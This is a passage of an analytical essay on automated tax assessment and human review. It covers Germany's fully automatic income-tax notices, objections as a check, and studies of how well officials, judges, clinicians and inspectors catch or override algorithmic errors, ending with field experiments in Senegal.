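- **Authorities keep the time that the software saves.** If they gave much of it back to officers for checking, along with access to the original documents, then the officers could rework more of the files.

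## The case for automatic assessment with people handling objections

If an officer's signature adds nothing to a determination, the tax authority could stop requiring it. Supporters of this third view would let software openly issue mechanical determinations without an officer's signature, and have officials handle unusual returns and taxpayers' objections.

Automatic assessment is appealing partly because it gives officers more time for the returns they still check. Suppose an office has ten minutes for each of 1,000 returns. If software alone assesses the 600 that need only matching and addition, officers have 25 minutes for each of the other 400. The authority also cannot blame an officer for missing an error in the 600, because no officer approved them.

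Taxpayers can often tell when an output is wrong, which gives supporters of this view a reply to sceptics who say that officers can't easily do so. The caterer in Leeds, for example, knows that the £9,000 was a loan. If people with wrong bills object more often than people with right ones, an officer who opens only objectors' files will find more errors per hour than one who opens files at random.

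### How Germany assesses a return without an official

In Germany, the tax office generally assesses what taxpayers owe. Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025) explains that the office issues a formal notice based on the return, third-party data and risk analysis, and that a notice issued by software has the same legal effect as any other. A law in force since January 2017 allows the office to issue notices without any official's involvement, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on the reform. European data-protection law restricts decisions made solely by software but lets member states authorise them by statute.

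Section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code, the general law on tax procedure, lets tax offices make, correct or cancel assessments purely by automated means, according to the text reproduced in Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung*. They may use the information they hold and what the taxpayer has declared, as long as nothing calls for an official to handle the individual case. The need for an official therefore depends on what is in the return, not on the type of taxpayer.

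Take a nurse in Stuttgart. Her employer has already reported her wages to the tax office, and her health insurer has reported her contributions. Under section 150(7), these figures count as her own declaration unless she enters something different in a field provided for the purpose. Her return then goes through the automatic route unless one of four things happens, which sections 88(5) and 150(7) set out in the English translation published by juris:

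- The risk filter picks it out. Officials must review every return that the filter marks as needing review.
- A random draw picks it out. The system has to send "a sufficient number of cases" to officials for comprehensive review, whether or not they look risky.
- An official picks it out. The system must leave officials free to choose cases themselves.
- The nurse asks for a person. The return must include a free-text field where she can explain why, in her view, an official should deal with it. If she writes there that her employer reported a bonus she never received, the return leaves the automatic route.

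Otherwise the software issues the notice. The notice need not carry an official's name, and the office may leave out the reasons if the case does not merit them. It may also skip the usual step of hearing the taxpayer first. *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), adds that the office should skip this hearing when it replaces the taxpayer's own figure with one that a third party had to report electronically. If the nurse declares lower wages than her employer did, she may first learn from the notice that the office used the employer's figure, and an objection is then her first chance to dispute it.

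The random draw also lets the tax authority estimate how often the software is wrong. If officials thoroughly review 10,000 randomly chosen returns and find 300 that the software would have got wrong, the estimated error rate is about 3%, including errors that nobody thought to write a filter for. The Fiscal Code also requires regular reviews of whether the filters work. But it does not say how many randomly chosen cases are "sufficient", and it forbids publishing details of the system if that could jeopardise consistent and lawful taxation, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

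### How many German returns take this route

The latest national figures come from the federal government's October 2025 answer to members of parliament, in Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). For the state of Baden-Württemberg, the figures up to 2024 come from Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025), and the figure for 2025 comes from Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026).

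| Year | Income-tax cases assessed fully automatically, Germany | Baden-Württemberg |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.9% | 12.6% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 12.9% |
| 2024 | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| 2025 | – | 18% |

Eight years into the reform, an official was still involved in about five out of six cases. Paper returns explain only part of this, because taxpayers filed 81% of income-tax returns electronically in 2024. German tax offices have a reason to assess more returns automatically, since nearly 6,900 of their posts were vacant that year.

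This system is easily mistaken for AI. The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* describes German assessment as fully automated with machine learning since 2017. In Baden-Württemberg, opposition politicians asked about the 18% after the finance minister reportedly said that AI systems handled those returns. His ministry replied that it used AI only for research, managing knowledge, and summarising or translating public information, and not to process returns. The ministry is the better source on its own software, though it answered for only one of Germany's sixteen states. If the other states work similarly, the German system shows that a tax authority can issue binding assessments without officials, but not that a machine-learning model could do the same job.

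### Daly's argument from the rule of law

Daly makes the most developed argument of principle for more automation, although he does not want to remove officials. In his account, the rule of law means that officials must act only with legal authority, and people must be able to know beforehand what the law will demand of them. Daly thinks AI could bring tax authorities closer to this ideal than they are now. He also accepts that AI poses real threats to the ideal, which legal scholars mostly focus on.

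One of Daly's reasons is that software could explain decisions better, in letters like those already described. Another is that officials should apply the law as written. They fail to do so when a landlord hides rent and nobody notices, and data matching catches more such cases. Daly mentions that the share of tax due but unpaid in the UK fell from 7.5% in 2005–06 to 4.7% in 2018–19, and that some observers credit HMRC's Connect. This is weak evidence, because Connect only started in 2010 and many other things could have reduced the share.

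He also argues that software could settle people's tax affairs sooner. German and British authorities can ordinarily open an audit for up to four years after a return, a limit that dates from when they worked on paper. If AI can find problems faster, legislatures could shorten the limit, but taxpayers will not benefit unless they do. The Netherlands, Slovakia and the UK have left their limits unchanged, and in 2020 Germany extended its limit for suspected fraud.

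Daly is cautious about software that estimates risk. A tax authority tends to accept many false alarms because it would rather audit an honest taxpayer than miss a dishonest one. That is tolerable if an alarm leads only to questions. But in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the authority disallowed some parents' claims because they used a childminding agency it believed to be fraudulent, though perhaps as many as a fifth of those parents were innocent. In Poland, a high risk score for VAT fraud could get a company's bank account frozen for 72 hours, extendable to three months. Daly wants a person to check before the authority takes measures like these. His argument therefore supports automatic calculation from declared facts much more than automatic action on suspicion.

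German law also meets his demand for clear legal authority better than British law does. The Fiscal Code lets software make assessments and attaches safeguards, whereas the UK's Finance Act 2020 lets a computer carry out HMRC's responsibilities without listing any safeguards. But he criticises both countries for keeping their risk systems secret. He doubts that secrecy protects much revenue, because ordinary people can't easily change residence or nationality to avoid a filter.

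Supporters of this view want tax offices to be open about letting software decide, but Germany's are only partly so. When asked how taxpayers learn that only software has processed their return, Baden-Württemberg's ministry pointed to general information on the tax offices' websites. Taxpayers who assume that an official has checked their notice have less reason to check it themselves.

### Canada and South Africa

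Canada is automating an earlier step, filing the return. The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) invites people with lower incomes and simple tax affairs to use a service called SimpleFile. A law-firm article on Mondaq reports that the government aims to start large-scale automatic filing in 2027 and to reach about 5.5 million people by 2029. The Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, who handles complaints about the CRA, wants automatic filing to include everyone whose situation is simple.

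The article also cites an estimate by Alexandre Laurin of the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, that only about a third of returns are simple enough for the CRA to complete from data it already holds. The law firm concludes that automation cannot reliably handle the other two-thirds. That goes too far, because a return may be missing only one receipt, and software may be able to do the rest once the taxpayer supplies it. The estimate is better read as a limit on how many people could avoid filling in anything. It isn't comparable with Germany's 16.7%, which counts returns that taxpayers filled in and no official handled.

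The South African Revenue Service (SARS) sends some taxpayers an assessment it has prepared from third-party data. In *Use of AI by SARS does impact on taxpayers' rights*, Setho reports that Gert van Heerden of the South African Institute of Taxation thinks people expect these assessments to be simple and just agree to them. If a third party has submitted a wrong figure, he says, taxpayers have to find out for themselves what it was and how to correct it. Van Heerden works with tax practitioners, who lose business when people accept an assessment without help, and he describes what he sees in practice rather than a measured rate. The problem is still plausible, because people can agree to a figure already entered without looking up their income, which a blank form would require them to do.

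The taxpayer may also have reason not to check the prepared assessment closely, because agreeing to it saves her money if it leaves out income that nobody reported to SARS. But if it leaves out a deduction that SARS couldn't have known about, she loses money by agreeing and may never find out.

### Objections as a substitute for prior review

Objections can replace an officer's earlier check only to the extent that people with wrong assessments object. Suppose again that 30 of 1,000 assessments are wrong, with 20 charging too much and 10 too little. Taxpayers have no reason to object to a bill that is too low. If half of the overcharged taxpayers object and win, objections correct 10 of the 30 errors, a detection rate of 33%. Even if every overcharged taxpayer objected successfully, the rate would be only 67%.

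Chambers' *Tax Controversy 2025 Comparisons* (2025), a guide by tax practitioners, reports that more than 70% of objections in Germany have historically been resolved in the taxpayer's favour. This success rate is a poor guide to how many errors go uncorrected. In the example, if another 4 people object without good grounds and lose, 10 of 14 objections succeed, or 71%. If only 5 overcharged people had objected, along with 2 who had no case, the success rate would still be 71%, but the detection rate would have fallen to 17%.

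The German figure isn't specific to automatic assessments either. A taxpayer can also win an objection by sending in a receipt she had forgotten, in which case neither the software nor an official made a mistake.

Objections to assessments that follow an audit succeed much less often, according to Chambers, although the guide notes that nobody tracks them separately. This could be because officials who investigate first make fewer mistakes. But disputes after an audit may also involve harder questions, or the authority may be more reluctant to give up a result its auditor worked for.

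Many overcharged taxpayers have good reasons not to object. The amount may be small, or advice may cost more than the error. Baden-Württemberg assessed almost 750,000 income-tax cases automatically in 2024. If one faulty rule had added €40 to each bill, taxpayers would have lost about €30 million, and few of them would have spent an afternoon trying to recover €40. A single objection could be enough to fix this kind of error, provided that the authority then corrects the rule and every bill it affected. The department behind Robodebt did not do this when it lost individual appeals.

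Critics can describe Robodebt as this third view put into practice, since software raised the debts and people who disagreed had to say so. Supporters can reasonably reply that an annual figure could not settle entitlement to a fortnightly benefit, so the decision was never mechanical on the data the department had. The nurse's annual wage, by contrast, is the figure needed to assess annual income tax on her pay. Supporters who make this reply must accept a strict condition. Before automating, an authority would have to show that its data settle the legal question, and it could not treat a taxpayer's failure to object as proof.

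### Discretionary decisions

Objections work best when there is a right answer. If HMRC's software decided how careless the caterer had been and set her penalty, an official would form an opinion on it only if she objected, and would start from the software's figure. Two taxpayers who had behaved identically could end up with different penalties because only one of them objected.

Some questions of this sort might still suit software. Daly suggests rule-based systems for particular kinds of dispute, such as those over residence, but warns that a system covering audits in general could grow so complex that even experts would struggle to follow it. A law firm's article on Mondaq makes a similar point about Canada's anti-avoidance rules, which can depend on what people intended. Even where the law calls for judgement, officials are not necessarily better than a formula, so researchers in Dakar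 compared the two on property tax.

A tax authority also cannot always separate mechanical returns from discretionary ones in advance. A nurse's wages are a matter of record, but if she also claims a room at home as a study, an official may have to decide whether she really uses it as one. Her return then contains both figures that software can settle and a claim that the official has to judge, often with the software's calculation already on the screen.

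## How often reviewers catch a machine's errors

The official who judges the nurse's home study may not notice an error in the software's calculation beside it. Sceptics of human review expect her to miss most such errors. To test this, researchers need outputs that they independently know to be wrong, and tax offices seldom have these. Field experiments with tax officials mostly compare the officials' judgement with an algorithm's, so the closest evidence on catching errors comes from other public services and from medicine.

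### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

Green discusses a child-welfare tool used in Allegheny County, where a software fault created something close to this test. In August 2016 the county began showing its hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from government records on the family. If the model rates a child's risk of removal from home highly enough, the report is also labeled "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated. But some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one the model would have given on the correct data.

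De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared displayed scores with recalculated ones in a dataset of 11,802 reports. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. Staff often made up for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Later visits suggest that they chose well, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

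The results are weaker for scores that were too high. Staff investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. They therefore rejected 34% of the labels overall and 43% of the wrong ones. Rejecting 34% at random would have caught about 34% of the wrong labels, so their judgement added only about nine percentage points. Below the highest scores, there was no clear sign that staff spotted overestimates. This matters for tax because an overestimate costs the taxpayer money.

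De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did as well as they did. Staff had information from the call itself and could look up the original records, which were still correct. They had also learned the job before the model arrived, so it is unclear whether staff hired later would do as well. The study could not test these explanations because it looked back at decisions already made. It also measured how staff coped with bad inputs, so it gives less evidence about errors a model makes when its inputs are correct.

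An officer is in a similar position to the hotline staff if they can open the caterer's bank statements, but not if they have only the software's summary.

### Judges and restaurant inspectors

Staff at the hotline improved on some of the scores they saw, but people who override a machine often make the result worse. Bail decisions are an example, although they are hard to study because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed an offence.

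Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a statistical method to get around this problem. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some evidence suggests that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

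This fits Green's view that judges' departures from risk scores tend to make decisions worse, but it shows that some judges are exceptions. If a court could tell which judges these are, it might do best to let them override the scores freely and discourage the others from doing so.

Choosing which restaurants to inspect is closer to choosing which tax returns to audit. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a preliminary draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, evaluates a pilot in one inspections department. It compares three ways to choose restaurants: the inspectors' own rankings, a simple average of past violations, and a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. Over four two-week periods, the department gave inspectors lists of the top choices in random order.

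The algorithms' picks had over 50% more violations than the inspectors' picks. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks as the restaurants they had ranked highly themselves, so much of the gain was lost. Glaeser and colleagues found little evidence that inspectors had other good reasons for their choices, such as shorter journeys or more serious violations. Dislike of algorithms is also an unlikely explanation, because the department hadn't explicitly told inspectors that an algorithm was involved. The inspectors seem to have trusted their own rules of thumb about what makes a restaurant risky.

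If tax auditors behave the same way, an authority could buy a much better model for selecting returns and see little improvement in its audits. The simple average of past violations did nearly as well as the machine-learning model, so a more sophisticated algorithm would probably not have solved the department's problem.

### One override in a hundred

Clerks in Polish job centres, by contrast, seem to have rarely overruled the computer. From 2014, a scoring system used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could accept or refuse the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, according to "some early statistics", they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Critics of human review often quote a figure of under 1%, but the article confirms it only at second hand because it doesn't identify the statistics.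 The statistics also date from the early days of the scheme, which the government scrapped in 2019.

An override rate of 1% doesn't measure the share of errors the clerks caught. Clerks changed the group of about 10 in every 1,000 people. They caught every error if those 10 were the only people the computer had put in the wrong group, but at most 5% of the errors if it had misplaced 200.

Some evidence suggests that the truth was nearer the second case. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's state audit office found it ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. Staff who thought so little of the tool probably didn't sincerely agree with 99% of its results, although a tool can be useless to clerks and still sort people correctly. AlgorithmWatch says clerks rarely overrode the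 results mainly because they lacked time, and adds that they feared repercussions from supervisors.

The override rate can also hide disagreement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into groups rarely overrode it. They found that some clerks worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Clerks could do this during the computer interview, for example when they had to match a person's main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 listed answers. If a clerk chose an answer because it would produce the group she wanted, the computer would record that she agreed with its result.

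A tax officer could do something similar by recategorising a deposit before the software calculates the tax. The taxpayer would benefit from her judgement, but the authority would learn nothing about the software's mistakes and might conclude that it made very few.

Practice also varied between offices. In many areas the computer's result effectively determined the outcome, while elsewhere it was only one part of a wider assessment, so the national average of 1% doesn't describe either kind of office very well.

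### Checking drafts from a language model

The hotline and the job centres used software that produced a score or a category. If a language model drafts the reasons for a tax bill, the officer has to check pages of text. The closest studies of this kind of checking come from medicine.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians used a model's drafts to write discharge notes. An audit of 50 drafts found one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This is encouraging, but the test included only one error. Even if each physician had only a 50% chance of noticing it, at least five of the six would notice it about 11% of the time.

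The audit also found six omissions. When the physicians wrote notes on the same cases by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes, so the missing details were probably not very important. Omissions could still be the more serious problem for tax. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, warns that they may be especially hard to find.

The same review contains the most impressive figure in favour of checking. Human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcription errors often leave a word that makes no sense in its sentence, though, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read well. A doctor checking a record of her own consultation can also rely on her memory of it, but a tax officer wasn't present for the events she has to assess, such as the loan to the caterer from her brother.

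Other studies measure how much reviewers edit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* looked at clinic notes that software had drafted from recorded visits. In the 960 notes with data on editing, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual doctors. These figures don't measure how many errors the doctors caught, since a doctor who changes very little may have read every word and liked the draft, while one who rewrites two-thirds of it may be fixing the style and leaving an invented symptom in place.

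Reviewers can also suspect an error without being able to correct it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed a case, saw a model's answer and tried again. When the answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than the first, or worse, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. But they rated the biased answers less favourably, so they seem to have had some suspicion. The estimates are extremely imprecise, and a physician whose answer stayed the same may have been right the first time. Still, the study is a useful warning for tax offices, because an officer who distrusts a draft has to know the correct determination, or at least where to look for it.

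Other clinicians don't use the drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians who sent 919 messages with a drafting tool available. They started from a blank reply in 42% of cases, and only 227 of the messages, about a quarter, kept more than a tenth of the suggested text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom adopted the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. Ignoring a draft is much harder when it summarises 147 pages of receipts than when it is a short reply you could write yourself.

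Ignoring a model can also be a mistake. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Models have changed a lot since then, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the trial shows that a reviewer can have access to a better answer and not benefit from it.

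*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) calls it an open question how reliably people can identify a language model's hallucinations. The paper reports that a coding model tested on a statistical task frequently made errors of catastrophic size. It argues that human checks may not stop such errors, and gives examples such as a law firm that filed documents citing invented judgments. These cases show that some errors get past reviewers, but nobody counted the ones that reviewers stopped. Very large errors should also be the easiest to catch. A tax officer would query a caterer's bill of £9 billion, but could miss an error that produced a plausible bill of £9,000.

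### Why rare errors are harder to find

The clearest estimate of how far a wrong suggestion can mislead a professional comes from an experiment on mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 images, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

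| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced reviewers did better, but even the best group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The study used made-up suggestions for a rating, so we can't infer from these results how often an officer would miss an error in a drafted determination.

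The experiment also had a high error rate, with 30% of the later suggestions wrong, compared with 3% in the earlier example of 30 wrong assessments in 1,000. Reviewers probably do worse when there are fewer errors to find. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Probability explains part of this. Suppose that 80% of wrong drafts look slightly odd to the officer, but so do 10% of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, she will see 240 wrong drafts that look odd and 70 correct ones. An odd-looking draft is then wrong 77% of the time, so it is well worth opening the bank statements. If only 30 are wrong, she will see 24 wrong drafts that look odd and 97 correct ones, and an odd-looking draft is wrong only 20% of the time.

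If the reviewer investigates only when an error is more likely than not, her detection rate falls from 80% to zero. She is as diligent and observant as before, but she has learned, correctly, that odd-looking drafts are usually fine. To keep her detection rate at 80%, her employer would have to accept that about four out of five of her investigations will find no error.

Her experience with the software makes this harder. With an error rate of 3%, there is a 54% chance that 20 drafts in a row will be correct, and research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues shows that people rely more on a system they have seen perform well. Any error she misses also looks to her like a correct draft, so unless somebody tells her about it later, she will think the software is more accurate than it is.

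Taxpayers can be better off even when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. If software gets 300 of 1,000 assessments wrong and the officer catches 80% of the errors, 60 people receive wrong bills. If better software gets only 30 wrong and the officer catches none, 30 people do. The authority would be right to prefer the better software, but it could not tell those 30 people that an officer's review had protected them.

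### When people defer and when they resist

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the type of task partly explains why radiologists followed bad suggestions while restaurant inspectors ignored good ones. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle know the answer, such as whether an engine is on fire. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in predictions about what people will do, where every method is bound to make mistakes. People rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake.

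Tax work includes both kinds of task. A list of undeclared deposits is a diagnosis, while a risk score is closer to a prediction of what an audit would find. On this theory, the same officer might accept the list too readily and dismiss too many of the scores.

The Polish clerks don't fit the theory. Their software also made a kind of prediction, about how hard it would be for someone to find work, but they almost never openly rejected its results. Lack of time and fear of supervisors may have mattered more than their opinion of those results. In the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, time pressure and complex tasks make people rely too much on a machine, while being accountable to others for a decision makes them rely on it less. The effect of accountability presumably depends on what a person has to justify, since a clerk who must justify only her overrides has a reason to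 agree with the software.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more when an answer is harder to verify independently, and that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong answers more often. Like Green, it reports that explanations can backfire. It also describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice greatly increased their chances of a correct decision and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. A tax authority that wants its officers to benefit from good software therefore also has to consider what they will do when the software is wrong.

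People resist algorithms for other reasons. They are more willing to use an algorithm if they have some control over its output, even when their changes make it less accurate. The restaurant inspectors appear to have resisted when a recommendation didn't match their own idea of a risky restaurant. That reason isn't specific to machines, so they might have ignored a colleague's list too.

Two experiments tested for automation bias by checking whether people follow advice more when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a human expert. Participants had to assess teachers and saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The researchers found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more than the expert.

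In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people accept a prediction more easily when it matches what they already believe about a group.

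Officials may behave differently, especially if a scandal such as the Dutch childcare-benefits affair has taught them to watch for this. But if selective adherence occurs in a tax office, an average detection rate could hide it. An officer who believes that caterers hide cash may accept the £9,000 without opening the loan agreement, but question the same figure in a dentist's file. If she reviewed equal numbers of errors against dentists and caterers, she could catch 95% of those against dentists and 65% of those against caterers and still have an overall detection rate of 80%.

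## Whether tax officials' judgement improves on an algorithm's

An officer who suspects the software is wrong still has to find a better answer. The best evidence on whether tax officials can do this comes from two experiments that economists ran with Senegal's tax administration. In one, officials valued property much less accurately than a formula did. In the other, audits found more evasion at firms chosen by inspectors than at firms chosen by a risk score.

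### Property values in Dakar

Property owners in Senegal owe an annual tax of 8.6% of the rent that their property earns or could earn, with a discount for people who live in their own property. Somebody has to estimate that rent, and in Dakar there is little evidence to use. Most rental agreements are informal, and officials found a contract for only 2.6% of rentals.

In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) used the city's first digital property census to compare three ways of making the estimate. They randomly split 94 neighbourhoods, containing about 41,600 properties, into two equal groups.

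- In the first group, officials asked the occupants about the rent. If nobody could tell them, or the answer seemed unrealistic, they used their own judgement.
- In the second group, officials entered 18 features that they could see from the street, such as the type of cladding. A formula combined these with the property's location and its size on satellite images. The officials did not see the result.
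- The researchers also applied a simpler formula to the second group. It used only size and location, so it needed nothing from the officials.

To judge the results, the researchers hired licensed property assessors and could compare their valuations with the census for 2,289 properties. The government would ideally send these assessors to every property, but they cost ten times as much per day as its field officials.

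| | Officials' judgement | Formula with officials' inputs | Formula without officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in average error, compared with officials | – | 45% | 56% |
| Average spread of tax rates, as a share of the median rate | 143% | 60% | 46% |
| Median tax rate on the cheapest fifth (4.4% under the law) | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Median tax rate on the most expensive fifth (8.6% under the law) | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

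The officials' worst mistakes were on expensive properties. They valued the typical property in the top fifth at 23% of its market value. The owner of a building that could earn 20 million CFA francs a year (about $36,000) should owe 1.72 million in tax, but would owe about 396,000 at that valuation.

Owners of similar properties also got very different bills. Differences between the visiting officials explained 34% of the variation in the size of the errors when officials used their own judgement, and 9% when they only entered features into the formula.

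The exception was the cheapest fifth of properties, which the simpler formula typically valued 24% too high, while officials valued them 17% too low. Officials still made larger errors on average, but they were less likely to overcharge the owners of cheap homes. If the government especially wants to avoid overcharging them, Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving the cheapest fifth to officials and using the simpler formula for the rest. Some owners would still be unprotected, because the government would have to predict which properties belong in the cheapest fifth and would miss about 17% of them.

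The officials undervalued expensive properties mostly because they didn't know what such properties were worth, rather than because rich owners had bribed them. When the researchers showed them a photograph of an expensive property and asked for its rent, with nobody there to bribe them, their average answer was 31% of the true value. In the census, they also undervalued expensive properties whether or not they had met the owner.

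Officials also showed a bias when they valued properties from photographs. They valued the same property about 31% lower when the researchers told them that its owner was retired. This seems to reflect their sense of fairness, since 42% of them disagreed that it was fair for a retired owner to pay the tax. Senegal's tax law bases the value on the market, so this leniency departs from the law, though some people might welcome it. It is also uneven, because a retired owner visited by a stricter official would not benefit.

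Neither practice nor a fact sheet about property values in the region helped the officials improve. They were significantly less accurate than the formula that used officials' inputs until the researchers excluded the worst 39% of officials.

Officials also made that formula less accurate by entering features wrongly. It used more information than the simpler formula, so it should have been more accurate, but they made enough errors that it did worse. The type of cladding caused the most trouble, probably because it had six categories that take some expertise to tell apart. A person who supplies the software's inputs can therefore introduce errors before anyone reviews its output.

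The study's main weakness is that it used the assessors' valuations both to build the formulas and to judge them. To address this, Knebelmann and colleagues repeated the comparison on properties they had not used to build the formulas, and the results barely changed. They also built formulas from the values and rents that owners and tenants reported. These were less precise but still tended to beat the officials.

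A more basic limit of the study is that the assessors' valuations, which the formulas essentially imitate, are human judgements too. The formulas did better than temporary employees with four days of training, but the study can't show that they would do better than the expert assessors.

### Whether taxpayers minded the formula

The same study partly tests Hirschhorn's claim that citizens want a person to make important decisions about them. The researchers described both methods to almost 4,000 property owners and asked which they preferred. Of these owners, 50.3% preferred the formula for the Dakar region, but only 44.5% preferred it for their own property. Support ranged from 37% among owners of the cheapest properties to 58% among owners of the most expensive, even though the latter had the most to lose from accurate valuations.

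These preferences had little effect on whether people said they would pay. The researchers showed each owner a hypothetical bill, randomly varying the amount and whether a formula or an official had set it. Halving the bill raised the share willing to pay by 10.2 percentage points. Using the formula instead of an official raised it by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. After the researchers explained that the formula gives similar properties similar bills, the effect rose to 2.9 points, which is still only weak evidence that the method matters.

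Owners behaved similarly in the census. For 4% of properties, the owner visited the tax office, complained or appealed. The share was 1.3 percentage points higher where the formula was in use, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the size of the bill.

Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that the government need not expect much resistance. That seems right for this tax, but a majority still preferred an official for their own property. The survey asked people to choose between an official and a formula, so Hirschhorn could reply that many who chose the formula would still want an official to check its figure.

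### Choosing firms to audit

The second experiment compared two ways of choosing which firms the tax administration should audit. Inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme, and the other half came from a transparent risk score. When they registered the trial as *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) wrote that inspectors may have useful private information about firms, but that leaving the choice to them also makes it easier for them to discriminate.

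The inspectors did better than the algorithm, but published versions of the study give different margins. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues' *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, a discussion paper from September 2025, reports that audits chosen by the score were 18 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 89% less evasion. The World Bank's version originally gave the same figures, but its current abstract gives 17 points and 47%. These are the latest figures, since they are also in Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, which the World Bank created in January 2026.

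If the inspectors' half of the programme detected 100 million francs of evasion, the score's half would have detected 11 million on the earlier figure and 53 million on the later one.

None of these abstracts explains the change. It may have come from the World Bank's check of the calculations, which took place between the two versions. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reran the code for a third submission and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. This makes a simple calculation error in the later version unlikely, but it doesn't show that the researchers chose the best way to measure evasion, and the result seems sensitive to that choice. As recently as 2024, Brockmeyer's *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* reported that both kinds of audit detected a similar amount of evasion and that the audits chosen by the score were faster. The claim that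 inspectors' choices were more likely to lead to an audit has held up much better than any estimate of how much more evasion they found.

The missing audits could account for part of the shortfall. Suppose inspectors carried out 80 of every 100 audits they had chosen themselves and 63 of every 100 chosen by the score. If every audit detected the same amount of evasion, the score's half would detect 21% less. To reach the 47% shortfall, each of the score's audits would also have to detect about a third less, assuming the 47% counts firms that nobody ended up auditing. The score's choices may therefore have been better than the 47% suggests, with inspectors leaving some of them unused, as the restaurant inspectors did. General hostility to algorithms does not obviously explain this, since 80% of the tax inspectors said they favoured using data to select audits.

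The size of the firms could account for some of the rest. An earlier draft, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), found similar rates of evasion in both groups, but inspectors had chosen larger firms. If two firms each hide a tenth of their tax, auditing the one that owes 500 million francs will find ten times as much as auditing the one that owes 50 million. An inspector who chooses the larger firm therefore brings in more money, even if she is no better at spotting evaders.

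Bachas and colleagues report that a more sophisticated algorithm would have helped only moderately. They tested a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data.

### Estimates from Italy and Pakistan

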